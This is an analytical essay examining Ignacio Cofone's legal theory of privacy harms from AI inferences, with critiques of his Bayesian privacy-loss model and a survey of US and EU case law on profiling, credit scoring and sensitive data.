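# Ignacio Cofone on privacy harms from AI inferences

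## What does Cofone mean by an inference, and how much can AI infer?

Ignacio Cofone is a legal scholar at Oxford University, where he holds a chair in the law and regulation of AI. He argues that AI systems harm people through what they infer about them, and that privacy laws built around consent and data collection miss most of this harm. Before Oxford, he held the Canada Research Chair in AI Law and Data Governance at McGill University and worked with Canada's privacy commissioner on an overhaul of Canadian privacy law, according to the Oxford Law Faculty's profile *Ignacio Cofone*. He developed his argument in two main works. *Privacy Harms*, a 2018 article he wrote with Adriana Robertson, distinguishes losing privacy from being harmed. In his 2023 book, *The Privacy Fallacy*, he proposes rebuilding privacy law on tort law, the rules about harm done to others, instead of contract law,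 the rules about voluntary agreements. He now studies how law can prevent and remedy harms from machine inferences, including those that cost the victim no money and those that reach people through data about somebody else.

In this debate, an inference is a conclusion about a person, usually a probability, that a system draws from data that do not state it. When a pharmacy's software concludes from a recorded sale of prenatal vitamins that the buyer is probably pregnant, the sale is a fact and the pregnancy is an inference. Lawyers worry most about inferences of sensitive traits, such as health, sexual orientation, religion or political opinion, which many laws protect more strictly than other facts about a person. The list of sensitive traits varies by country. China's includes location data and anything about a child under 14, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum note in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*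 (2025). Most such inferences come from profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

### From other people's data to one person's probability

Suppose a social network wants to know which of its American users are Democrats. Some users state their party on their profiles. Developers gather the other data the network holds about those users, such as the pages they like and the number of friends they have, and set some of the users aside. They train a model on the rest, adjusting it to match the stated party as often as possible. They then test it on the users they set aside and, if the score satisfies them, run it on people who never stated a party. If 80 percent of the self-declared users with a certain mix of likes were Democrats, a new user with the same mix gets a probability of about 0.8. Someone must then choose a cut-off to turn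 that probability into a label, and this user would count as a Democrat if the cut-off were 79 percent but not if it were 81 percent.

The information about her politics came from strangers who resemble her, not from anything she disclosed. Cofone calls personal data relational because data about one person also reveal things about others who resemble or know that person. A company that knows only someone's age, gender and place of residence can already infer a good deal about them from data on people who share those three characteristics.

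Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make the procedure easier. Their training text already links the name of a drug with the illness it treats, so a developer can ask the model without first preparing a special training set.

Cofone's examples come mostly from business. In *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, a May 2025 essay, he cites Spotify, which builds personality profiles from what people listen to, and language models that learn from online forums to predict mental health traits or political views from how a person writes. *Harm and Power in the Information Economy* (2024), a post on his publisher's blog, adds health insurers that estimate risk from wearable devices and a US Department of Homeland Security program that looks for security threats in social media posts and can put people on watchlists. He also lists Uber's estimate of demand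 for rides, but that is a conclusion about a market. It becomes one about a person only if it draws on something like her battery level to judge what she will pay. He offers all of these as illustrations and gives no error rates.

Advertisers can also use an inference without anyone recording it. After a lawsuit over discriminatory housing advertisements, Facebook agreed to remove a filter that let advertisers select users by "ethnic affinity." Cofone objects that this changed little, because advertisers could still select people who liked Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network, or gay tourism websites. The advertiser can infer from these likes that the users are Latino or gay, even if no database labels them that way.

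### Is a deepfake an inference?

Cofone adds deepfakes to his 2024 list, writing, "Deepfakes are also inference-made." A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, video or recording of a real person, and he has in mind cases like that of a New Jersey girl who sued a classmate for making and sharing explicit pictures of her. The problem has grown since. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 users found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would generate sexualized images of real people without their consent from ordinary photos posted online.

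The sentence is a fair description of the mechanism. An image generator that undresses a woman in a photograph has no data about her body. It generates what is statistically likely given her photo and the pictures of other people in its training data, much as the political classifier predicts a missing party affiliation.

Deepfakes differ from predictions, though, because a prediction is a claim about a person that can be true or false, and its buyer wants it to be true. A fabricated nude works as such a claim only for viewers it deceives, and the victim suffers even when everyone knows the picture is fake. If "inference" covers deepfakes, it covers anything a generative model makes from someone's data, even a holiday snapshot with a bluer sky, and the word becomes too broad to be of much use. Cofone's 2025 essay handles the matter better by treating deepfakes as a harm that results from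 AI's use of personal data and leaving them out of its list of inferences. Deepfakes and predictions do have a common cause, since in both cases a company's model makes something new about a person from data she shared for another reason. But accuracy, which matters a great deal for predictions, is hardly an issue for deepfakes.

### What a language model found on 465 phones

There is now fairly direct evidence about predictions. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app called PRIVA-SEE and paid 465 adults in the United States $15 each to run it on their own phones. Participants granted the permissions that social media apps commonly request, and the app uploaded up to 5,000 calendar entries, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photos. Two open models from Meta's Llama family, one for text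 and one for images, then guessed at the owner's health, politics, relationships and habits. A further step chose the five guesses most likely to be sensitive, specific and correct. The whole process took under three minutes on average. The owner then rated each guess.

Participants rated 48.8 percent of the inferences accurate, 16.7 percent somewhat accurate, 13.1 percent somewhat inaccurate and 17.8 percent extremely inaccurate. They rated the small remainder neither accurate nor inaccurate. These figures cover all topics together. A quarter of the inferences concerned location and 17.4 percent concerned money, while medical conditions made up 8.5 percent, religion 4.5 percent, mental health 2.6 percent, politics 2.4 percent and sexual orientation 1.4 percent. The overall figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the system infers sexual orientation, for example, because only about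 thirty guesses concerned it.

The individual cases are more informative than the averages. One participant's calendar had an entry celebrating two months on Concerta, and the model concluded that the owner had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which the drug is prescribed to treat. This took little inference, since the drug's name nearly states the diagnosis. Another calendar revealed a sister-in-law's pregnancy through an ultrasound appointment with a name attached. A contact labeled as a precinct chair and another for "Democratic Poll Greeting" suggested work for the Democratic Party. The model had weaker evidence when it inferred that one participant belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many members live in the area. The guess was correct, but the same reasoning would have produced the same answer for every neighbor.

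Wrong assumptions about income accounted for a third of the inaccuracies that Radway and colleagues classified, typically because the model had judged the owner's income by the neighborhood. Their sample was poorer than the country as a whole, which may have made this worse. Another 18.7 percent of the inaccuracies had once been true but were out of date. In 11.9 percent, the model attributed a fact to the wrong person, as when it concluded from her daughter's photograph that a participant had a horse.

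Radway and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound, since an advertising company would have far more photos, computing power and time. That is plausible, and the Llama models they used were well behind the best systems by the time the results appeared. But other features of the design tend to raise the figures. The app favored screenshots and photos in folders with names like "private," and the system could pick its own five best guesses, whereas an insurer needs an answer to the same question about every applicant. Almost a quarter of the inferences were about "you or someone close to you," which is easier to get right than "you." I also would not rely on the researchers' comparison with commercial data brokers, who in an earlier study got people's gender and age bracket right only 24.4 percent of the time, because the brokers had to answer a set question while the system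 could choose what to guess.

### The case against "everything from everything"

Some privacy scholars go much further than these results. They reason that if AI can infer anything about anyone from any data, the law may as well stop distinguishing sensitive data from other data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum, of Cornell Tech, call this position privacy nihilism and reject its premise that AI can infer "everything from everything." They object that developers fit complicated human traits to whatever data are available, whether or not the data have anything to do with those traits. They call this conceptual overfitting.

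Their best example is a well-known study of depression and Instagram. Researchers paid online workers to fill in a standard depression questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy by their scores, and trained a model to tell the groups apart by features such as the colors in their photos. A clinician would consider the questionnaire alongside interviews, medical history and a physical examination, but the study treated the score alone as definitive. Engelmann and Nissenbaum have similar doubts about models that read political orientation from faces, and about what they call proxy hopping, in which one inference is used to make the next. One such project used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was moving, then used the movement to infer an emotion. Errors accumulate with each step. If each step is right 80 percent of the time and the errors are independent, both steps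 are right only 64 percent of the time.

So they doubt inferences about contested or many-sided traits (political and sexual orientation, mental health, emotion) from data with no evident connection to those traits. Most of the striking results on the 465 phones are different, because the connection is clear, as it is between a note about Concerta and a diagnosis. Guessing church membership from a home address is closer to what they criticize, as are several of Cofone's examples, especially inferring personality and emotion from music.

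Their objection is stronger against claims to knowledge than against commercial use. An advertiser only needs to be right somewhat more often than its competitors, and a bare correlation can achieve that for as long as it lasts, even without a theory of why certain likes go with certain votes. Engelmann and Nissenbaum themselves mention insurers that set premiums by credit score on purely statistical grounds. They also concede, and Cofone agrees, that what AI can infer, though short of "everything," seriously challenges any law that protects data by type alone.

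### When the inference is wrong

Cofone sometimes writes as if AI inferences were accurate. He says AI "enables knowing far more about people than what they disclose," and "knowing" implies that the inferences are true. When he objects to exposure, such as a company learning of a pregnancy or an illness, his argument depends on the inference being accurate. The doubts about inferences from music and faces weaken his argument in those cases.

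Much of the rest of his case does not depend on the inferences being accurate. In the same essay he objects that predictive policing systems disproportionately misclassify people from racialized communities, a harm that comes from the error itself. Even a highly accurate classifier can make many such errors. Suppose 5 percent of people have an illness, and a classifier is right 90 percent of the time about both the sick and the healthy. Among 1,000 people, it flags 45 of the 50 who are ill and 95 of the 950 who are not. About two thirds of the people it flags are healthy, and an insurer that acts on the flag will charge them as if they were ill.

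People seem to mind inaccurate inferences more than accurate ones. Participants in the study by Radway and colleagues were comfortable with 66 percent of the accurate inferences but only 27 percent of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some of the discomfort was practical. One participant, whose income the model had overestimated, did not want the tax authorities or a burglar to make the same mistake. Others were happy for a company to think they were richer than they were. A false inference of this sort reveals no true fact about the person, so it fits awkwardly into a theory that starts from the loss of privacy, however much damage it does.

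## When does an inference become a privacy harm?

Cofone separates three things that people usually group together as "losing privacy." A privacy loss occurs whenever someone becomes more certain about a fact concerning a person, whether that is good or bad. For example, a radiologist who reads a scan becomes much surer about the patient's health, and nobody calls that a wrong. A privacy harm is the wrong of causing an unjustified privacy loss by exploiting the person's information. A consequential harm is a further injury that follows, such as a lost job or a higher insurance premium.

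Cofone (2023) mentions April Cox in *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, the first chapter of his book. The staffing company Randstad turned her down after a drug test showed that she took methadone to recover from a former addiction. Randstad's new certainty about her treatment was a privacy loss, and the lost job was a consequential harm. Cofone also sees a privacy harm, because the test combined information an employer might have reason to ask about with medical facts that were none of its business.

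### Privacy as the width of a curve

Cofone and Robertson (2018), in *Privacy Harms*, model privacy loss mathematically. They imagine an employer, Ben, who wants to know how good a worker Abby would be. They call this her "type," which could also be her wealth or the most she would pay for something. Ben cannot observe Abby's type, but he knows roughly how good workers are in general, so he starts with a bell curve on which values near the average are most likely. Then he picks up clues about her, such as where she went to college and how many jobs she held last year. Cofone and Robertson call these clues signals and treat each as a noisy reading of her true type.

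Ben combines the signals with Bayes' rule. For each possible type, he multiplies his earlier probability for it by the probability of this signal if Abby were that type, then rescales the results to add up to one. His new curve is usually narrower than the old one. Its standard deviation, which measures how widely the plausible values spread, is Abby's privacy with respect to Ben. Her privacy loss is the fall in that number.

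When the population and the signals both follow bell curves, the standard deviation after n signals is

σₙ = √( σ₀²s² / (nσ₀² + s²) )

where σ₀ is the spread of types in the population and s is the noise in each signal. Suppose both are 3. Ben's standard deviation falls from 3 to 2.12 after one signal, 1.73 after two and 1.5 after three. The first signal costs Abby 0.88, the second 0.39 and the third only 0.23.

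Abby may not feel the losses in that order. Cofone and Robertson assume that people value privacy for its own sake and mind a given loss more when they have little privacy left. A late signal may therefore hurt her more than the first one did, even if it hardly narrows the curve. Whether it does depends on how much smaller the late loss is and how much more sensitive she has become to losing privacy.

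In the model, privacy is a matter of degree, but courts have often failed to treat it that way. In 1997 Pamela Anderson and Tommy Lee sued Penthouse for publishing intimate photos from a stolen tape. Cofone recounts that the judge dismissed the case because the material had already appeared elsewhere. Under the model, Penthouse caused new privacy losses, because each new reader has a separate curve that the earlier publication had not narrowed.

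The model also covers inferences about facts that nobody disclosed. In *Certifying Privacy Class Actions*, Cofone (2023) renames privacy loss "opacity loss" and imagines Google estimating what a user named Chasom Brown would pay for a flight. Google cannot ask him, so it starts from what people in general would pay and narrows the range using his age, then the four-star hotels he browses, then what he paid for earlier flights. Brown loses some privacy at each step, even if he never finds out.

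### Where the formula fails

Many sensitive traits, such as pregnancy, are either present or absent, so they do not lie on a bell curve. If an observer gives such a trait probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Cofone and Robertson do not work through such a case in their appendix, so the following test is not theirs. Suppose an insurer initially thinks a woman has a 5 percent chance of having an illness, because 5 percent of people have it, and later becomes 95 percent sure that she does. The standard deviation is 0.218 both times, so by the formula she has lost no privacy, although the insurer has learned nearly everything it wanted to know.

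The measure gives an even stranger result for a weaker inference. The illness classifier described earlier is right 90 percent of the time. When it flags someone, the probability of illness rises from 5 to 32 percent and the standard deviation rises from 0.218 to 0.467, so by this measure the person has gained privacy. When it clears someone, the probability falls to 0.6 percent and the standard deviation to 0.076, so that person has lost privacy. The average standard deviation over everyone tested falls to 0.131, so the measure does show a loss of privacy on average. A regulator could use it to estimate how much a company has learned about a population, but it gives the wrong answer for people with a rare trait, who often have the most to lose.

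Cofone and Robertson noticed something close to this when they discussed a lurid allegation about the student days of David Cameron, the former British prime minister. An observer who had been almost certain that nothing of the kind had happened is now less certain, so her curve widens. They conclude that Cameron has more privacy than before, even if the allegation is true. The curve has also shifted toward a worse opinion of him, so they classify the harm as damage to his reputation, which they treat as a separate interest.

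That is reasonable for gossip. It is much less convincing for a pregnancy or an HIV infection, which are nothing to be ashamed of but are among the first things many people would want to keep private. It also fits poorly with the rest of their article. They count the public disclosure of private facts as a true privacy claim because disclosure narrows the audience's curve, but by their own reasoning a surprising fact can widen the curve, and the facts people sue over are often surprising.

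The extensions in the appendix do not solve the problem. One allows curves of any shape but still defines the loss as the fall in standard deviation. Another covers many traits at once and applies the same definition to each. A third gives an observer who knows nothing a flat starting curve, which for a yes-or-no trait means 50 percent. Any movement from 50 percent lowers the standard deviation, so the problem does not arise. But an insurer knows how common an illness is and would not start at 50 percent.

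A better measure would be how far the observer's belief has moved toward the truth. Cofone's later wording is closer to this than his formula is, since in 2023 he asks whether the observer has "formed a better picture" of the person. The idea that people lose privacy by degrees therefore still holds, even though the standard deviation is the wrong way to measure the loss for many sensitive traits.

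### From loss to exploitation

In the 2018 article, harm depends largely on preference, so Abby suffers if she minds what Ben has learned. The book instead bases harm on a judgment about what the other party did. *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (Zeide, 2024) quotes the book's definition of privacy harm as "the wrong of producing unjustified privacy losses for others for private gain." Cofone calls this informational exploitation, by which he means profiting from people's information with disregard for the harm it causes them.

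To decide whether a loss of privacy is unjustified, a court would consider who was involved, what type of information it was, and how someone collected, processed or shared it. It would also ask whether the practice undermined the things that make privacy valuable, such as autonomy, trust, intimacy and democratic self-government.

Cofone applies this to Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, which shared its users' sexual orientation and HIV status with other companies. The case is an easy one for him. The platform profited from very sensitive information that people had entrusted to it, and it damaged a place that a marginalized community needed to be safe. Grindr faced a fine of €5.65 million under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, according to Kiehl, in *Who Else Might Be “Looking”?*

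That case mostly involved disclosure, but a later one involved an inference. New America's *Outed by Your Own Cell Phone* (2021) describes how The Pillar, a Catholic publication, used commercially available location and app data from Grindr to identify a priest who regularly used the app and visited gay bars. He resigned. The Pillar's certainty about him was a privacy loss, and his resignation was a consequential harm. Whether he also suffered a privacy harm is debatable, because he had a prominent role in the church's response to its sexual abuse crisis, and The Pillar could argue that the public had an interest in his conduct. Cofone lists factors for a court to consider in such a case but doesn't say how to weigh them.

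Cofone compares privacy harm with battery, the tort of touching someone without permission. A stranger who kisses a sleeping passenger commits battery even if she is unhurt and sleeps through it. The law treats the contact itself as a wrong and any bruise as an additional injury. By the same reasoning, a company can wrong someone through an inference she never hears about.

The comparison with battery is a good argument that an act can be wrong without leaving an injury. It is less helpful for identifying the wrong, because the main difference between battery and a medical examination is consent, and Cofone thinks consent to data practices is largely an illusion. Courts would have to rely on exploitation instead of consent to identify wrongful inferences, and exploitation is a far less settled idea.

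### The privacy fallacy and a false terrorist label

The "privacy fallacy" in Cofone's title is the mistake of holding that privacy has value in itself but protecting people only from tangible consequences, such as physical injury or financial loss. He illustrates it with the case of Tyler Clementi, an 18-year-old Rutgers University student whose roommate secretly filmed him with another man in 2010 and distributed the video. Clementi later killed himself. Cofone writes that someone who thinks preventing the suicide would have solved the invasion of privacy has fallen for the fallacy.

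This is a contradiction only for people who claim that preventing the consequences is enough to protect privacy. A judge can consistently believe that an invasion of privacy with no further consequences is a real wrong, but too slight or too hard to value for a court to compensate. Cofone needs a separate argument against that judge. He argues, fairly convincingly, that courts already compensate people for other intangible wrongs, including emotional distress.

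The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and labeled anyone with the same name a potential match. A class of 8,185 people sued (Solove and Citron, 2021, *Standing and Privacy Harms*). Their main claim was that TransUnion had not taken reasonable care to be accurate. On that claim, the Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. It ruled that the other 6,332, whose false labels had stayed in TransUnion's files, had no "concrete" injury and so could not sue in federal court.

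Congress had passed a law giving consumers the right to sue, but that did not help them. Under the decision, plaintiffs must show that their injury has a "close relationship" to one that courts have historically recognized. Hua (2026) warns that this requirement may keep many people from suing under data privacy statutes, which often create new kinds of injury. The problem is especially serious for inferences. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) observes that courts are much more willing to find harm once someone has revealed an inference or used it in a way that visibly affects a person. The requirement does not bind state courts, though Solove and Citron expect it to influence judges there too.

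TransUnion illustrates the courts' attitude well but, like other false inferences, fits awkwardly with Cofone's theory. Cofone and Robertson treat false signals mainly as a threat to reputation. Their basic formula cannot distinguish false signals from true ones, because it includes the number of signals and their noise but not their content. An observer who trusts a series of consistent false signals therefore becomes as certain as one who receives true ones.

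Cofone offers a better explanation in a later work, *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2* (2025), which argues that a company disrespects people's dignity when it profits by increasing their risk of material harm. TransUnion did this when it sold a crude name check that put thousands of people at risk of being mistaken for terrorists by the next lender who asked for a report. But this would be wrong even if no one had lost any privacy. If exploitation is what makes false inferences harmful, then a privacy harm does not always require a privacy loss, and the first of Cofone's three steps is less essential than he suggests.

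### When values conflict

Elana Zeide, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, accepts the three-part distinction but doubts that courts can apply it when privacy values conflict. She gives the example of schools that look for signs of self-harm or violence by monitoring what students read and write online. The monitoring may save one student's life but may also discourage another from reading about a subject she would rather not discuss with her teachers. Cofone lists the values without ranking them, so a judge would find reasons on both sides and no guidance on which should prevail.

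Cofone anticipated the complaint that his standard is vague, and he responds that courts already use loosely defined social norms to decide whether conduct is "reasonable" or "highly offensive." Zeide answers that he is asking more of judges, who would have to choose between contested values as well as apply a standard to the facts. In his 2025 reply, Cofone quotes her description, concedes the point, and accepts that his proposal shifts power to courts, which could have significant drawbacks in some countries. His answer is candid, but it does not help the judge in the school case. He could have said, for instance, that preventing serious physical harm justifies monitoring only when less intrusive methods have failed.

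Zeide also objects to the idea of exploitation itself. The idea fits companies that sell data, but schools and hospitals often monitor people to protect them. She maintains both objections in *Recognizing Privacy Harm* (2026), written for a collection that grew out of a workshop on Cofone's book in March 2025, a month after his reply.

His reply loosens the definition a little. He writes that people lose privacy under any amount of surveillance but suffer a privacy harm when the surveillance is exploitative, meaning that it uses them for "self-serving ends," which include more than profit. A school that monitors its students mainly to protect itself from lawsuits would therefore cause a privacy harm. A school that wants to prevent suicides, but buys bad software and reports the wrong children, apparently would not, even though its good intentions leave the children no better off. Cofone also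 points to the European Court of Human Rights, which awards damages for privacy violations by governments, as a model for valuing privacy harm. Governments seldom violate privacy to make money, so he seems to accept that there can be a privacy harm without a profit, though his definition still requires "private gain."

### When an inference helps

Nikita Aggarwal, who studies consumer finance law, raises a different difficulty, which is that AI inferences can increase people's autonomy as well as reduce it. Suppose a nurse has always paid her rent but has no credit history. A lender that looks only at credit files may refuse her. If it can infer from her bank records that she is reliable, she gets the loan. A law that treated every inference as a harm would count this one as a harm too, even though it got her a loan she wanted.

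Cofone answers the charge that his theory would condemn all data processing by distinguishing privacy losses from privacy harms. The lender's inference causes a privacy loss, but not every loss is harmful. The distinction lets a court consider what people gain as well as what they give up. It also explains why he can object to a company that charges some customers more because it infers that they badly need a product, without objecting to the nurse's loan.

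Credit scoring is harder because the same model produces both kinds of result. Suppose the lender also scores the nurse's neighbor and charges him a higher rate. The company, type of information, method and profit motive are the same in both cases. If the neighbor has suffered a privacy harm, it is hard to see why the nurse has not, unless the difference is his higher rate, which Cofone would classify as a consequential harm. A court could instead judge the scoring system as a whole, but it would then have to decide how many loans for people like the nurse justify a higher rate for people like her neighbor, and Cofone's reply does not offer a way to do that.

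## Why do rules about data collection miss inferences?

Most privacy laws deal with inferences indirectly, by regulating the data that go into them. A company must tell people what it collects, often has to ask their permission, and must use the data only for the purposes it announced. Cofone argues that these rules suit one customer dealing with one company. He gives three reasons why they fail once the company can infer things that nobody told it.

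The most obvious reason is that people cannot consent to inferences they cannot predict. A woman who lets an app record her location knows what she is sharing, but she cannot know what a model will infer from it next year, and the company may not know either. Reading the privacy policy would not help her. Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1*, adds that consent still matters to privacy. He objects to online agreements that millions of people click through, which he does not consider meaningful consent.

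Consent also assumes that each person decides only for herself. Because data are relational, her agreement exposes people like her, who were not asked. They can't protect themselves by refusing, either. If one of 10,000 people withdraws her data from a model, the model's patterns barely change, and the company can still apply them to her.

Cofone's last reason is that discretion has shifted from thousands of bank tellers to the few people who design scoring systems. Thirty years ago, Cofone writes, a teller decided on a mortgage by looking at the applicant's income and budget, but today a credit score partly or wholly determines the decision. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, has a similar influence on bail and parole.

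This explains why inferences matter more than they used to, but not why rules about collection miss them. The shift also makes bias easier to detect. A biased score harms customers everywhere, not just those of one prejudiced teller, but an auditor can run the score on ten thousand applications and count the refusals, which nobody could have done with thousands of tellers.

### A fitness band and a higher premium

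In one of Cofone's examples, insurers that infer health risks from wearable devices may raise premiums for entire demographic groups, even if nobody's own data are compromised. He gives no details, but suppose a health insurer offers a discount to customers who wear a fitness band, and 20,000 accept, including Ana, a 55-year-old bus driver. The insurer uses a model to infer from their heart rates, sleep and past claims that bus drivers in their fifties have an unusually high risk of heart disease. It then raises the premium for everyone in that group, including Tom, who refused the band.

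The insurer must notify Ana that it records her heart rate and sleep, and broadly why, but it cannot describe a conclusion its model has not yet reached. It also notifies Tom that it uses his age and job to set his premium. That is accurate, but he learns nothing about the 20,000 strangers whose heart rates determine what his age and job will cost him. People who aren't customers may fare worse. *Privacy by proxy*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of Bob, whom a company flags for higher insurance screening. Under most laws, he would get no notice and no right of access, because he never used the service and the company has not identified him.

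Ana consented to the recording before anyone knew the result. A stricter law could require the insurer to tell her the result and ask permission to use it. That would largely answer Cofone's point about unpredictable conclusions, but it wouldn't help Tom, because the insurer learned about him from colleagues who had consented.

Purpose limits are more useful. If the insurer collected the band data to reward exercise, it cannot simply reuse them to set prices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this rule to an AI agent that services a woman's loan and, unasked, infers a protected trait. The paper argues that the inference is unlawful under India's data protection act because nobody told her of that purpose, though the regulator has yet to rule on the point. But the company writes the purpose, so an insurer that announced from the start that it would use the data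 for "assessing risk and setting premiums" can use them to set prices without breaking the rule.

European law puts some limits on announced purposes. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that a social network such as Facebook cannot use all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data, according to Chrysostomides' *Data protection judgment in Case C-446/21 Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland*. But limits on what a company collects do not restrict what it may infer from that data. Cofone (2026), in *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI*, finds this gap in a Canadian proposal that would let federal institutions collect only the data they need. An institution could meet that requirement and then run the same data through a model that predicts benefit fraud.

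Ana's heart rate probably counts as sensitive data, but Tom's age and job do not, even though the insurer uses them to estimate his risk of heart disease. Cofone's white paper lists similar cases. Companies can infer religious practice from location, and sexual orientation or illness from purchases. They can also classify a user by race from a photograph taken to check that the user is a live person.

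The remaining protections are access and deletion. Ana can ask to see her data, and in the EU she may also be able to demand an explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts how a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. In February 2025 the CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the credit agency had actually used her data. The customer knew whom to ask because the phone company had refused her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that people cannot ask for the correction of an inference they cannot see.

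Deletion does even less, because by the time the insurer erases Ana's records, its model has already been trained on them. Cofone (2026), in *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, makes the same argument about data brokers, the companies that compile and sell personal profiles. A victim of abuse may get her address removed, yet her abuser can still work out where she probably lives from her relatives' records, her job history and signals from her devices. Even a poor inference can help him, since five candidate addresses are easier to check than a whole city. Cofone says the law makes a "category error" by regulating transactions in data instead of the production of knowledge. He accepts that a current address on a broker's site can be enough to cause harm, so deletion is still worth having.

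The rules therefore give Ana some protection and Tom almost none. Whether Tom has a privacy complaint is less clear than Cofone suggests. Insurers grouped customers by age and occupation long before fitness bands existed, and bus drivers may have more heart disease. If Tom's premium is unfair, the most direct remedy is a rule on which facts insurers may use to set prices. Such a rule would protect him however the insurer reached its conclusion, and would belong to insurance law as much as to privacy law.

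### Race without a race column

Cofone's second case is credit scoring. He writes that automated systems disproportionately deny loans to minority applicants even when the data leave out race, because zip codes and purchasing patterns carry much of the same information.

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for a loan. One zip code has 800 of the Black applicants and 200 of the white ones, and a second has the rest. A model rejects 30 percent of applicants from the first zip code and 10 percent from the second, whatever their race. It therefore rejects 260 Black applicants and 140 white ones.

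Cofone attributes such results to "inferences such as those drawn from zip codes." But the model in this example infers only whether people will repay, not their race, so a rule against inferring sensitive traits would miss the problem just as a rule against collecting them does.

Removing the zip code doesn't fully solve the problem either. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* explains that it is far from obvious what counts as a proxy for race. Income, for example, correlates with race but also affects whether a person can repay. Collection-based rules can even make discrimination harder to detect, because nobody can count the 260 and the 140 without knowing the applicants' race. Antidiscrimination law looks like a better tool because it can start from the results, but in the United States, programmers leave race out partly to comply with that law, which tends to favor color blindness.

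### The inference economy and Solove's dilemma

Other scholars share much of Cofone's diagnosis. Alicia Solow-Niederman named the "inference economy" in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022). A review of her draft in Jotwell, a journal about new legal scholarship, uses Clearview AI as an example. Clearview scraped millions of photos from Facebook, LinkedIn and Venmo to build a facial recognition service. Rules about users' choices barely apply to it, because the people in the photos were never its users. The review also notes that obscure startups can now build powerful models. This complicates Cofone's picture of power passing to a few designers, because even if each model replaces many human decision-makers, the number of companies with models is growing.

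Privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) that inferences defeat notice, because the company ends up with facts it never told people it would have. He argues that they also defeat the category of sensitive data. His main example is the retailer Target, which used purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins to identify pregnant customers. If the law treats all data that could reveal a sensitive trait as sensitive, strict rules will apply even to records of cotton ball purchases. If it does not, a company can get around the rules by buying harmless data and inferring sensitive traits from it.

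Solove supports this with studies that inferred race from Facebook likes with 95 percent accuracy, party affiliation with 85 percent and drug use with 65 percent. A coin toss would answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, so likes reveal a lot about race but rather little about drug use. Engelmann and Nissenbaum's objection to "everything from everything" likewise suggests that the law need not treat all data as equally revealing. The dilemma is also less severe if the law focuses on what a company is trying to infer. Target set out to find pregnant women, and a regulator could act on that aim without deciding whether data about cotton ball purchases is sensitive.

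### What existing law already covers

After listing inferences by Uber, Spotify and others, Cofone writes, "None of these inferences are covered by traditional protections such as individual consent." This is a fair criticism of clicking "I agree," but it would be too broad as a description of privacy law. Under the GDPR, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that a company also has duties of fairness, accuracy and data minimization, whatever the ground. It also cautions that an accurate record can still lead to an unjustified conclusion, so how well these duties protect people from such inferences depends largely on whether regulators apply them to the conclusion too.

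The CJEU has moved partly in that direction. Its 2022 ruling in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20) concerned a Lithuanian law that required people who received public funds to declare their interests. The authorities published the declarations online, including information about the person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner," according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. A partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. The court decided that data "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive trait receive the same protection as data that reveal it directly, according to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

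The ruling counters the claim that the law considers only data as collected. It probably covers an estimate of Ana's heart disease based on her sleep. Tom's case is harder because driving a bus only makes heart disease somewhat more likely, whereas a partner's name comes close to stating a person's orientation. The ruling also covers only traits on the GDPR's list. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) observes that the ruling creates no general protection for inferences about mental states, so a mood or personality that Spotify infers from someone's music may fall outside it.

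The CJEU went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay, and lenders used its scores. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, but SCHUFA's scoring could escape it if only the lender made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

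In this ruling, the score counted as a decision because of what lenders did with it. Cofone therefore overstates the ruling when he concludes that the inference step is legally significant "independently of the downstream decision." Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, lists three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision about an individual, automated processing alone must produce it, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. A score that a lender weighs lightly, or that a broker stores for later, may meet none of them. Cofone is more convincing when he warns that companies can avoid the article by having an employee approve nearly everything the model recommends.

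California's privacy law explicitly includes inferences in its definition of personal information, so Californians can ask to see what a business has inferred about them. Cofone (2020) recommended that Canada also include inferences in its definition, in *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report*. California's right to delete is narrower, since it covers information that the business collected from the consumer, which on its face excludes what the business inferred. Colorado treats certain inferences as sensitive data and attaches duties of deletion, disclosure and purpose limitation, according to IAPP.

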